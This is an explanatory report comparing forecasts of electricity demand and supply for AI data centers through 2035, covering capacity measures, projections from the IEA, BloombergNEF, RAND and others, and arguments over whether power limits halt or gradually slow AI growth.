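# How fast electricity supply for AI data centers can grow in the 2030s

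## How much power AI data centers use, and what forecasters expect by 2035

A data center is a building or campus full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies have used data centers for decades to store files, host websites and process payments. AI data centers, a newer kind, hold large numbers of accelerators, chips that carry out many calculations at once (most commonly graphics processing units, or GPUs). Their owners use these chips to train AI models and then to run the models for customers, a step called inference.

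The world's AI data centers had a combined capacity of about 30 gigawatts (GW) in the last quarter of 2025, according to *AI energy use*, a collection of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, or enough for 750,000 to 1 million homes by the rule of thumb in Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025). AI data centers' power needs have roughly doubled each year. That pace can't last long, and analysts disagree about how the growth will end. Some expect it to halt around 2030 as power runs short, and others expect a gradual slowdown. A more optimistic group thinks suppliers will build whatever the AI companies are willing to pay for.

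### Power, energy and capacity

Forecasters publish some figures in gigawatts (GW), which measure power, the rate of energy use, and others in terawatt-hours (TWh), which measure the total energy used. A data center that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh, because a year has 8,760 hours. Dividing a yearly total in TWh by 8.76 therefore gives the average power in GW.

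A power plant's nameplate capacity is the most it can produce under ideal conditions, which for a gas plant means cool weather and every part working. Its firm capacity is the part of that output planners count on in the hours when supply is tightest. If those hours fall on winter evenings, a 1 GW solar farm without batteries has a firm capacity near zero. Capacity factor is average output as a share of nameplate capacity, so a 1 GW solar farm that averages 0.25 GW over the year has a capacity factor of 25% and produces about 2.2 TWh.

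The same ambiguity causes more confusion with data centers. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, separates the computing load that a facility's design allows from its interconnection capacity, the maximum that the owner asks the grid to supply. Owners ask for much more than they use because they want spare equipment in case of failures and room for maintenance. The report puts average use at around 50% of interconnection capacity but warns that the evidence for this is thin. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, gives a similar average of 48% of installed capacity for data centers worldwide in 2025. A "1 GW data center" therefore probably averages about half a gigawatt, although the grid has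 to be ready to supply more.

### From fuel to chip

New data centers in the United States often use electricity generated from natural gas. Drilling companies produce the gas and pipeline companies deliver it, with federal approval where a pipeline crosses state lines. A utility or an independent power company burns it in a turbine from one of a few manufacturers, and a transformer raises the voltage for transmission. Utilities own most of the transmission lines, but in much of the country a regional grid operator decides which plants run and helps determine whether the lines can carry enough power for a large new customer. PJM Interconnection, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, has more data center demand than any other American region, with about 16 GW at the end of 2025, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT),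 which runs most of that state's grid, had 8.9 GW.

At a substation near the site, transformers lower the voltage again. The local utility usually controls this step, overseen by state regulators, but some large customers build the substation themselves. Past the meter, the data center's operator is responsible for routing the power through backup batteries and more transformers to the server racks, and for running the cooling. A company that generates its own power on site can do without the transmission lines, but it has to obtain the turbines and fuel.

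Epoch AI attributes about 40% of an AI data center's power to GPUs, the chips that do the AI work. Smith and colleagues estimate that American facilities with AI equipment used 1.145 units of electricity in 2024 for every unit that reached the computing equipment, so cooling and electrical losses took about 13% of the total. If both figures hold, most of the rest goes to ordinary processors, memory, network links and other parts of the servers.

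### What AI uses today

The 30 GW estimate is for capacity, and is comparable with the peak demand of New York State. Average use is lower. The IEA's figures allow a rough check. The agency expects AI-focused data centers to use around 465 TWh in 2030, somewhat more than three times their use in 2025, which implies 150 TWh or a little less in 2025. That is an average of about 17 GW, or some 35 GW of capacity if these sites run at the same 48% utilization as other data centers. The two estimates are reassuringly close, given that the organizations use different methods and probably differ in what they count as "AI".

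Data centers of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* puts world electricity use that year at 28,600 TWh, so data centers used about 1.7% of it. AI-focused sites used less than a third of the data center total.

The sources seem further apart on the pace of growth. The IEA found that electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, well short of a doubling. Timing probably explains part of the gap, because capacity that opens late in the year adds little to that year's total. The IEA's own satellite tracking of the newest AI sites fits the faster rate. Their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, equivalent to slightly more than doubling every year.

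In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that American AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. That is much lower than doubling every year would give, since 30 GW doubled five times is 960 GW. Even if all of the 30 GW in 2025 had been in the United States, reaching 100 GW by the end of 2030 would take growth of only 27% a year, or 46% if half of it had been. The 100 GW figure therefore implies a large slowdown, which seems reasonable because two more doublings past 960 GW would take AI's capacity above the world's average electricity use for all purposes in 2025, about 3,300 GW.

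### How computing can grow faster than power

AI companies buy electricity in order to compute, and each generation of chips does more computing per unit of energy. The relation is a simple product:

growth in computing = growth in power × growth in energy efficiency

The computing power of AI data centers grows each year by the growth in their electricity supply multiplied by the gain in hardware energy efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that this efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, a factor of 1.4. If power doubles in a year, computing grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8. If power does not grow, computing can still grow by a factor of 1.4 a year, or 5.4 over five years.

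The 1.4 may overstate future gains. The IEA puts the average gain of leading AI chips over the past decade at 30–40% a year and finds that progress is gradually slowing. At 30%, five years with flat power would multiply computing by 3.7. The estimate also describes new hardware, and a company's whole stock of chips improves only as new chips join it. When the stock is growing fast, most of it is new, but once power stops growing, the owner has to retire working chips to make room for better ones. Smith and colleagues assume that accelerators last five years on average, so an owner who waits for chips to wear out would see the benefit later.

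Software has also become more efficient. The IEA cites research in which the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months. These gains have not reduced AI's electricity use so far, because as computing gets cheaper, people use more of it and for more demanding tasks. Generating video or running an AI agent through a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply.

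### The forecasts

Forecasters of data center demand start from one of two kinds of evidence. Some count the sites that are operating, under construction or planned, and allow for those that will never open. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, used such a count for the main forecast in *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026). Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026) did similar work in *Powering Intelligence 2026* for EPRI, a research institute that serves the power industry.

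The IEA and Smith and colleagues instead start with server shipments, multiply by the electricity each server uses, and add cooling and other overheads. BloombergNEF does something similar in a second scenario, which starts from expected sales of AI chips. Its *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a study of grid policy, gives a worldwide figure for 2035.

| Forecaster | Date | Scope | Method | Forecast |
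|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrovsky (Epoch AI) | July 2026 | US, AI only | Past trend | Perhaps 100 GW by 2030 |
| BloombergNEF, main forecast | July 2026 | US, all data centers | Project count | 118 GW installed in 2030, 194 GW in 2035 |
| BloombergNEF, chip scenario | July 2026 | US, AI servers only | Expected chip sales, with no other constraint | 207 GW added from 2023 to 2033 |
| BloombergNEF, worldwide | November 2026 | World, all data centers | Global demand outlook | 2,354 TWh in 2035 |
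| IEA, base case | April 2026 | World, all data centers | Server shipments | 945 TWh in 2030, 1,193 TWh in 2035 (other cases: 942 to 1,637 TWh) |
| IEA, base case, AI part | April 2026 | World, AI-focused data centers | Server shipments | 465 TWh in 2030 |
| Wilson and colleagues (EPRI) | February 2026 | US, all data centers | Project count, state by state | 9–17% of US electricity in 2030 |
| Smith and colleagues (Berkeley Lab) | June 2026 | US, all data centers | Server and chip shipments | 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521 to 843), or 11.8% of US electricity |

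Some of the forecasts appear to disagree only because they report different measures, such as average power and capacity. Smith and colleagues forecast 649 TWh for 2030, an average of 74 GW, which would require 148 GW of interconnection capacity at 50% utilization. At the same utilization, BloombergNEF's 118 GW of installed capacity would use roughly 520 TWh, near the bottom of the Berkeley range, though the two definitions of capacity do not match exactly.

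Combining AI with other data center uses causes similar problems. The 194 GW figure for 2035 covers all American data centers, and BloombergNEF expects AI to account for more than half of US capacity. Smith and colleagues attribute 55% of all data center electricity in 2030 to AI servers, excluding their share of cooling and networking.

Other differences between forecasts are real. The IEA and Berkeley Lab use closely related models, yet the IEA expects American data centers to use 426 TWh in 2030 and Berkeley Lab expects 649. Smith and colleagues trace the gap to assumptions about chip shipments and acknowledge that the data are weak. Buyers order chips only six months to two years ahead, so market analysts have to project later shipments. The supplier of the shipment data also assigns all custom AI chips, such as those Google and Amazon design for themselves, to the United States, although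 some run abroad. Cutting AI chip shipments by 15% lowers Berkeley Lab's 2030 estimate to 578 TWh, while assuming an average chip life of four years instead of five lowers it to 590.

The largest swing in their results comes from how hard the servers work. Smith and colleagues calculate average power as

average power = busy power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

where utilization is roughly the share of time a server spends busy. Take a server that draws 10 kilowatts when busy. With utilization of 20% and idle power at 20% of the maximum, which are their main assumptions for inference in 2030, it averages 2 + 1.6 = 3.6 kilowatts. Raise both to 30% and it averages 3 + 2.1 = 5.1 kilowatts. That change lifts the national total from 649 to 782 TWh without a single extra chip. Inference will probably account for most AI use by then, and nobody has published good measurements of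 either number. One consequence matters for the grid: the same chips need the same connection in both cases, so the uncertainty is mostly about fuel and much less about how many gigawatts of capacity a site requires.

Forecasts that count projects depend mainly on how many are finished. EPRI's low scenario, in which data centers use 9% of US electricity, assumes that most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning will be running by 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives a medium scenario of 13%, which includes all projects under construction, three quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning. The high scenario, as the American Public Power Association summarized it, includes all projects in advanced planning and 30% of those in early planning. AI's popularity affects these scenarios only by changing how much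 developers finish. They may well finish less than they announce. BloombergNEF found that companies with no existing data centers had announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, totaling 87 GW.

Forecasters also differ in whether they account for shortages. The IEA's base case includes bottlenecks in energy equipment and in chips, including a shortage of high-end memory that caps production at around 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Smith and colleagues leave out any change in the availability of grid power. BloombergNEF's chip scenario is limited only by chip sales and is 63 GW above the main forecast by 2033, a gap the firm attributes to energy constraints. The full gap is wider because the chip scenario counts only AI servers. Forecasts that leave out supply limits are useful for estimating how much power buyers want, but they can't show whether that demand will be met.

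Forecasters disagree most about how much power data centers will use worldwide in 2035. BloombergNEF forecasts 2,354 TWh, which would be about 7% of global electricity. That is nearly double the IEA's base case and well above the 1,637 TWh in the IEA's highest case, which assumes that the bottlenecks clear. The IEA calls its 2035 numbers exploratory because its shipment projections run only about five years ahead, and it sees more room for consumption to exceed its projections after 2030.

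### How the forecasts have moved

BloombergNEF's forecast has changed the most. In April 2025 the firm expected about 78 GW of American data centers by 2035. In December it raised that to 106 GW, which Axios described as conservative compared with estimates from Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and others. By July 2026 the forecast was 194 GW, up 83% in seven months and about 2.5 times the April 2025 figure (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). For 2030, Utility Dive reported that BloombergNEF's forecast is in the middle of outside estimates, which cover a range about 100 GW wide. S&P expects more than 180 GW in 2030, while BloombergNEF expects 118 GW.

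EPRI has also raised its forecast. In 2024 it said data centers might use up to 9% of US electricity by 2030, and 9% is now its low scenario.

Forecasts based on chip shipments have been much steadier. The IEA barely changed its 2030 base case from 2025, judging that booming investment and tighter bottlenecks roughly cancel out. Smith and colleagues now expect US data centers to use 464 TWh in 2028, the middle of the range their laboratory published in 2024. They also lowered their estimates of past use, partly because chip makers had shipped fewer GPUs in 2023 and 2024 than earlier data suggested.

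This pattern suggests that much of the upward revision reflects announcements. American developers added 101 GW to the list of planned projects between December 2025 and July 2026, which raises any forecast based on that list. The IEA warns that only a limited and uncertain share of such projects may be built, which is one reason some analysts think the forecasts are too high. But announcements can't explain all of the revision, because installed capacity has also grown faster than forecast. Utility Dive reported that American capacity passed 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16% more than BloombergNEF had forecast for that date.

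### Hard limits and tapers

All of the central forecasts show data centers continuing to grow through 2035. In BloombergNEF's main forecast, American data center capacity grows by about 20% a year from 2025 to 2030 and about 10% a year from 2030 to 2035, but the capacity added is similar in both periods, at 71 GW and then 76 GW. Growth in the IEA's base case slows more sharply, from about 14% a year to about 5%. Both forecasts cover all data centers, and the AI portion grows faster than the total.

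A taper is a gradual fall in the yearly growth rate while the total keeps rising. Suppose AI data centers in some country reach 100 GW of capacity in 2030, then grow by 40%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 10% over the next five years. Capacity rises to 140, 182, 218, 251 and 276 GW in 2035. The growth rate falls every year, but builders add more in the second year (42 GW) than in the first (40 GW), and still add 25 GW in the last.

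Under a hard limit, the power available to AI stops growing, or nearly stops, for several years. If AI data centers have the same 100 GW in 2030, up from 50 GW the year before, and suppliers then add only 1 GW a year, capacity reaches 105 GW in 2035. If chips keep improving by 40% a year and owners replace old ones promptly, computing still grows between five and six times in those five years, compared with about fifteen times under the taper.

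## The case that power stops AI growth around 2030

In 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most knowledge work) will either arrive by about 2030 or probably take much longer. Todd attributed progress in AI to more computing and better algorithms. The computing available for AI was growing about threefold a year and the research workforce was also growing quickly, but Todd thought neither could keep growing that fast much beyond 2030.

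In this argument, AI growth runs into several limits at about the same time. Training runs a few generations ahead would cost trillions of dollars, and Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing, also expects funding to slow growth. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many, but Todd thought fifty times would be a huge challenge. If computing and algorithms together improved by only 50% a year, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. So unless AI can do much of the research before growth slows, the chance of reaching AGI in any given year falls. Todd put the odds of the two outcomes at roughly 50:50, but said the estimate varied between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

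If chip sales stayed where they were when Todd wrote, AI chips would use over 4% of US electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase would take that to over 40%, which Todd said was possible but would require "a lot of power plants". The 4% figure was in line with other estimates. S&P Global reported in August 2025 that EPRI and Epoch AI expected AI to need more than 50 GW by 2030, over 5% of US generating capacity.

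The 40% figure somewhat overstates AI's share, because new data centers also increase total electricity use. If AI's use grows from 4 units to 40 while all other use stays at 96, the total is 136 and AI's share is 29%. The country would still need 36% more electricity, and it would need it in little more than three years if AI's demand kept doubling every year. More efficient chips would delay the problem by only one doubling of demand. If computing grows threefold a year, it grows tenfold in about two years. A 40% annual efficiency gain would halve the energy per calculation in that time, so AI would need five times as much power instead of ten times.

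Newer figures make a tenfold increase look harder. By Smith and colleagues' figures, AI servers alone would use about 6.5% of US electricity in 2030. Ten times that would be around 3,600 TWh a year, an average of about 410 GW.

Todd forecast that growth in computing would slow at some point between 2028 and 2032, and that progress would gradually slow too, but did not conclude that growth would halt. Anyone arguing for a hard limit would also have to show that nobody can build the power plants in time.

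### How 300 GW of plans shrinks to 82 GW

The best evidence for this case comes from RAND, an American research organization. *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) extrapolated AI's demand, apparently worldwide, to 68 GW in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030. RAND researchers then studied US supply in *Assessing the United States' Additional AI Power Capacity by 2030* (van Soest, Park and colleagues, 2025), which is probably the source of the RAND estimate in TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026).

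American companies plan to build 151 GW of new power plants on the grid by 2030 and 149 GW of on-site generation, about 300 GW of nameplate capacity in all. RAND reduces this to 82 GW of net available capacity, with 33 GW on the grid and 49 GW on site. Three deductions account for most of the reduction on the grid side, and a RAND commentary (2025) gives a rough idea of their size.

Many planned plants never open because the developer can't get financing, a permit or an affordable grid connection. RAND accounts for this with completion rates, the share of projects that reach operation. Raising every rate by one percentage point would add 5 GW of available capacity. (One percent of 151 GW is only 1.5 GW, so RAND presumably applies these rates to a much longer list of proposals.) Raising them by five points would add 26 GW and bring the net total to about 58 GW. That implies a starting point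 of 32 GW, almost exactly the grid figure that TechRepublic reports. If RAND's rates are only five points too low, the grid could therefore contribute nearly twice as much as estimated.

RAND also subtracts the old coal and gas plants that are due to close. It estimates that delaying half of these retirements would keep 22 GW available, so all of them presumably remove about 44 GW. Adding that to the 33 GW gives roughly 77 GW of new firm capacity before retirements. If that is right, the other deductions remove about half of the planned 151 GW, and closures offset more than half of what is left.

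The remaining large deduction comes from converting nameplate capacity to firm capacity, which means multiplying it by an accreditation factor that grid planners set for each type of plant. The factor is high for gas plants and batteries and low for solar and wind farms without storage. RAND estimates that pairing all solar and wind projects with batteries could add up to 30 GW between 2025 and 2030.

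Similar adjustments cut on-site generation from 149 GW to 49 GW, and even that may be too high. In March 2026 BloombergNEF counted only 2 GW of on-site gas generation running at data centers worldwide and about 7.5 GW under construction (Bloomberg Government, *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says*, 2026). By July the firm was tracking 124 GW of announced capacity. Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* reported that construction had begun on only a small share of it and that most projects had not disclosed an equipment supplier.

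RAND makes its estimate more pessimistic by assuming that data centers are inflexible. An inflexible data center needs its full supply every hour of the year, including the few hours when other demand peaks, so each gigawatt of AI requires a gigawatt of firm capacity. A data center that can cut its grid use during those few hours requires much less, because the grid has spare capacity most of the time. The 82 GW is therefore an estimate of how much new inflexible demand the country could serve, and flexible customers could be added on top of it. *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026), a summary of RAND's later research, estimates that reforms could add 92 to 297 GW by 2030.

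### How much would be left for AI

AI companies won't get all of the 82 GW, because factories, electric cars and heat pumps also need more power. *The arithmetic of availability* (Sercy and Reed, 2025), published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, puts growth from everything except data centers at 51 GW by 2030, a number taken from a Department of Energy survey. If those customers are served first, 31 GW remains for data centers. BloombergNEF expects American data center capacity to grow by more than twice that, 71 GW, between 2025 and 2030.

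That comparison overstates the shortfall because it sets firm supply against installed capacity. If data centers use about half of their capacity on average, 71 GW of new sites would draw about 35 GW, not far above the 31 GW of firm supply. But utilities have to plan for more than average demand, and new AI sites may use a larger share of their capacity than older sites do.

Sercy and Reed also made their own estimate of supply from past completion rates and each technology's performance at peak times. They expect 118 GW of new capacity to be available at peak times by 2030, against a need of 103 to 197 GW. The need consists of 33 to 109 GW of data center growth, the 51 GW from everyone else, and a reserve margin, the extra capacity that planners hold in case plants fail or demand is higher than expected. Supply would therefore be sufficient if data centers grow slowly, but 79 GW short if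 they grow fast.

Their method lists no deduction for retirements. Subtracting the 44 GW implied by RAND's figures would leave 74 GW, which is below even the low end of the need. With the same reserve margin, 74 GW could support about 60 GW of new peak demand. Other customers would take 51 GW of that, leaving 9 GW. This would strongly support the case for a 2030 limit, because nearly all the growth in AI's power would have to come from on-site generation, and little of that is under construction.

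However, they come from combining two models that don't quite fit together, and the weakest part is probably the plant retirements. Owners schedule closures years ahead based on expected prices, and an owner who can sell everything an old plant produces has good reason to keep it open. RAND's commentary recommends delaying closures where it is safe, although delays harm health and the environment.

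Local limits on power can arrive years before a national one. RAND found that most of the planned grid additions are in Texas, while some other regions could see little net growth or even a decline. This is a problem for a company that has to build in Virginia, but Texas may do just as well for a company that can put its chips anywhere.

Bank of America estimates a larger gap, according to Utility Dive. The bank thinks the United States could need more than 230 GW of new generating capacity over five years, while regulated utilities will add only about 93 GW. Independent power companies and data center owners also build plants, so the 137 GW difference is not a forecast of a shortage.

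### Gartner's warning

TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* described a 2026 forecast by Gartner, a market research firm, as a sign that power limits could halt data center expansion by 2030 if nobody addresses them. The word "halt" seems to be TechRadar's. Gartner's analyst Linglan Wang made the weaker claim that AI capacity is "now constrained by power availability".

Gartner doesn't forecast a halt either. It expects data centers worldwide to grow from 132 GW in 2026 to 290 GW in 2030, and their electricity use to rise from 565 to 1,200 TWh. (The two measures are consistent, since 565 TWh over a year is an average of 64 GW, or 49% of 132 GW.) Growth in electricity use slows only mildly, from 26% in 2026 to an average of about 21% a year after that. Gartner warned about power but still put the 565 TWh figure 13% above an earlier forecast.

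The warning rests on the judgment that electricity has replaced chips as the scarce input. In support, TechRadar cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that grids may need as much as $720 billion of spending by the end of the decade. Some evidence suggests that scarcity already delays construction. The research firm Sightline Climate found that about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 may open late or never, partly because power and grid equipment are limited, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. James puts the figure higher, at close to half of planned American projects, and reports waits of up to five years for large transformers.

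Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the IEA also found that power production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centers. The agency still expects demand to double by 2030.

### A shortfall in 2035

People most often cite BloombergNEF's July 2026 forecast, which projects 194 GW of American data centers in 2035, as evidence of a gap between supply and demand. Utilities have never connected more than 7.1 GW of data center capacity to the US grid in one year. BloombergNEF calculated that repeating this record every year through 2035 would leave a shortfall of 19 GW, even counting on-site gas.

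The calculation can be roughly rebuilt from the published figures. Adding 7.1 GW a year for ten years would raise the country's total by 71 GW, from 47 GW at the end of 2025 to 118 GW, which is 76 GW short of 194 GW. If the final gap is 19 GW, on-site gas must be covering about 57 GW, a little under half of what developers have announced.

If nobody closes the gap, data centers would reach 175 GW in 2035 instead of 194 GW, and their average growth from 2025 would be 14% a year instead of 15%. Even with no on-site gas at all, they would reach 118 GW, two and a half times the 2025 figure. Capacity in that case would keep rising by 7.1 GW a year, though its growth rate would fall from 15% in the first year to about 6% in the last.

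The gap is also small compared with the uncertainty in the supply and demand estimates behind it. Utilities could close it by connecting an average of 9 GW a year instead of 7.1. Grid connections at the record pace would have covered BloombergNEF's previous forecast of 106 GW without any gas, so the gap appeared only because the forecast rose. Mark Daly, a co-author of the forecast, told Latitude Media that its assumptions about how many projects get finished could be "too generous". If they are, the gap would be smaller, but AI would also have fewer data centers.

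The same arithmetic is more worrying for 2030. BloombergNEF expects 71 GW of growth by then, or about 14 GW a year, which is double the record for grid connections. Five record years would supply half of the increase. On-site generation would have to cover the remaining 35 GW or so, and 7.5 GW of it was under construction in March 2026. If power does sharply limit AI growth, this seems more likely in the late 2020s than in 2035, because developers ordering equipment now have nine years to prepare for 2035.

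### Used-up slack, full order books and a hard limit

People who predict a limit around 2030 often treat three different claims as one. The first is that American grids will soon run out of the spare capacity that has let new data centers connect without new power plants. There is good evidence for this. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in parts of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, reports that PJM may fall short of its reserve margin from 2029. Counting only existing plants and firm plans, it projects a shortfall from 2030 at MISO, another large grid operator, which is centered on the Midwest. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) puts more than half of North America at substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years.

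Once the slack is used up, each new gigawatt of demand needs a new gigawatt of supply, so growth depends on how fast companies build. ReliabilityFirst projects that PJM would meet its margin beyond 2035 if developers built everything in the region's interconnection queue. They won't build everything, but the shortfall from 2029 depends on how much they build before then.

Another claim is that equipment is sold out until some year, as gas turbine makers report. New customers then have to wait, but the factories keep delivering and, if anything, will run at full output until that date. Suppose AI data centers have 100 GW in 2030 and suppliers never expand their factories, so they can add exactly 15 GW each year, all of it sold far in advance. Capacity still reaches 175 GW in 2035, and annual growth slows from 15% to 9% rather than stopping.

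The year 2030 would be a lasting turning point only if supply could not grow afterward, and the example shows that even this would not be enough by itself to create a hard limit. The net new power reaching AI would have to fall close to zero. That could happen while construction continues, if the new plants' output only replaces retired capacity or goes to other customers, and RAND's figures suggest that this is a real danger on the grid. On-site plants would then have to fail as well, or AI companies would have to lose out to other buyers of power.

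A temporary stall is easier to imagine. Transformers with a five-year lead time that arrive in 2030 were ordered in 2025, and in April of that year BloombergNEF expected only 78 GW of American data centers by 2035. Suppliers who planned for that forecast could leave AI companies short of equipment for a few years around 2030, until the larger orders placed in 2026 were delivered. A stall of several years would count as a hard limit, though a temporary one.

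## The case that growth slows gradually as projects get larger

Long lead times can also slow growth without stopping it. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Yafah Second and Anson Ho (2025) estimated that every tenfold increase in an AI company's computing adds about a year to its lead times, measured from when it starts planning a new AI model to when it deploys that model.

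The argument depends on how investors behave. Investors aren't certain that more computing will pay off. If they were, they might fund a thousandfold increase at once. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to scale up in steps of perhaps tenfold, checking that each step earns money before they pay for the next. They can't check until the data centers are running and customers are using the models, so a longer lead time for one step delays every step after it.

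Lead times grow because larger projects need things that nobody has in stock:

| What the AI company needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
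| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Between the first row and the last, investment rises 10,000-fold and lead time rises by four to five years, which gives the estimate of about one year per tenfold increase. The power plant figure is somewhat optimistic. Large American plants have historically taken two to six years to build, but Epoch AI chose the low end because AI companies may be able to overcome some of the usual delays.

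### How a trillion dollars moves from 2030 to 2035

In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing, and Epoch AI estimated that this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth, 67 times as much, after 5.3 years, around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this until around 2035.

At first sight the delay should be much shorter. A 67-fold increase is only 1.8 factors of ten, so the lead time at the end is less than two years longer than at the start. But the company has to pass through every size in between, and the delays add up. Epoch AI gives only the two dates, but a simple calculation reproduces them. Divide the growth into stages of 2.2-fold, each of which would normally take a year. One stage is about a third of a tenfold increase, so the extra lead time grows by about four months from each stage to the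 next. It averages two months in the first stage and about 18 months in the fifth. After *n* stages the total delay in years is roughly

delay = 0.17 × *n*²

| Computing stock | Years at 2.2-fold growth | Accumulated delay (years) | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $33 billion | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| $73 billion | 2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| $160 billion | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| $351 billion | 4 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
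| $773 billion | 5 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| $1 trillion | 5.3 | 4.9 | 10.2 |

Growth in the stock slows from nearly doubling each year at first to about 36% a year in the fifth stage. The company's annual purchases still rise, from about $15 billion in the first stage to $166 billion in the fifth. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information, so a trillion dollars would buy at least 20 GW.

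Epoch AI expects the slowdown to make AI progress slower too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds on the same argument and uses OpenAI's projection of its computing. It finds that AI able to complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability would come seven years later than the past trend implies, assuming AI doesn't greatly speed up its own development.

### Why the effect might be smaller

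Epoch AI is confident about the direction of this effect but much less so about its size. Investors might not have to wait for a model to be deployed if better benchmarks, or better ways to predict its economic value, let them estimate its earnings sooner. Companies can also shorten lead times by spending more or by applying for permits before they have the funding. xAI built its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes up to two years. A government crash program could shorten schedules further, and so might robots or AI that helps with design, although Epoch AI considers this speculative.

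The essay is also inconsistent about its main number, the time a tenfold increase takes. It uses a year in most places, but it also says the increase could plausibly take four months "instead of 8 months". In the calculation above, eight months would put the trillion-dollar stock in 2033 or 2034, and four months would put it around 2032.

So far, the largest buyers have not slowed down much. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic as of November 2026, well above the 2.2-fold in the example. Builders have also been quick, taking the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana in late 2029 or 2030, but it now projects that Hyperion will have more computing power than any other site by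 January 2028. One sign of strain is that Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

The model also covers only one company's projects, but electricity demand depends on all projects combined. Companies can avoid some of the delay by building many medium-sized sites at once, as Anthropic is doing at five sites of 168 to 430 MW each. But this doesn't help when all the sites need equipment from the same few factories, so the lead-time argument is strongest for turbines, transformers and chips.

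OpenAI and Anthropic have also grown faster than the industry because they started with a small share, about 15–20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that if they keep quadrupling their computing each year while the world total triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that they can't grow much faster than total production. Continued quadrupling would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, but it sees no reason to expect growth to hit a "wall" in 2029, because even flat spending would keep adding computing for years.

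### The arithmetic of constant additions

Flat spending produces a taper in the same way as the earlier example, in which suppliers added 15 GW a year to 100 GW. If they add 30 GW a year instead, the total rises to 130, 160, 190, 220 and 250 GW in 2035, and growth falls from 30% in 2031 to 14% in 2035. In general, if the starting total is *T* and builders add *a* each year, growth in year *n* is

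growth = *a* / (*T* + (*n* − 1) × *a*)

| Added each year | Total in 2035 | Growth in 2031 | Growth in 2035 | Computing in 2035 compared with 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 GW | 175 GW | 15% | 9% | 9 times |
| 30 GW | 250 GW | 30% | 14% | 13 times |
| 60 GW | 400 GW | 60% | 18% | 22 times |
| Doubling every year | 3,200 GW | 100% | 100% | 170 times |

The last column assumes the same 40% annual gain in chip efficiency as before, which is probably too high.

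Adding 60 GW a year instead of 15 would only double the growth rate in 2035, from 9% to 18%. To keep capacity growing at 30% a year, builders would have to add 30% more each year than the year before, and 86 GW in 2035. If capacity doubled every year, it would reach 3,200 GW in 2035, and half of that would have to open that year. All the power plants in the United States have somewhat more than 1,000 GW of capacity, so 3,200 GW would be two to three times the US total.

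The middle case is fairly close to what companies are building now. According to *Powering AI*, a July 2026 report by the consulting firm McKinsey, developers are building American data centers at a rate that requires almost 30 GW of power a year. That figure covers all data centers and is about twice the rate in BloombergNEF's forecast for the years to 2030. Percentage growth also slows in McKinsey's forecast. In its middle scenario, the computing equipment in American data centers needs 121 GW in 2030 and seven times today's level by 2035. If "today" means about 37 GW, which McKinsey's figures imply for 2025, the 2035 total is around 260 GW. Growth would then fall from 27% a year before 2030 to 16% after it, while yearly additions would rise from 17 to 28 GW.

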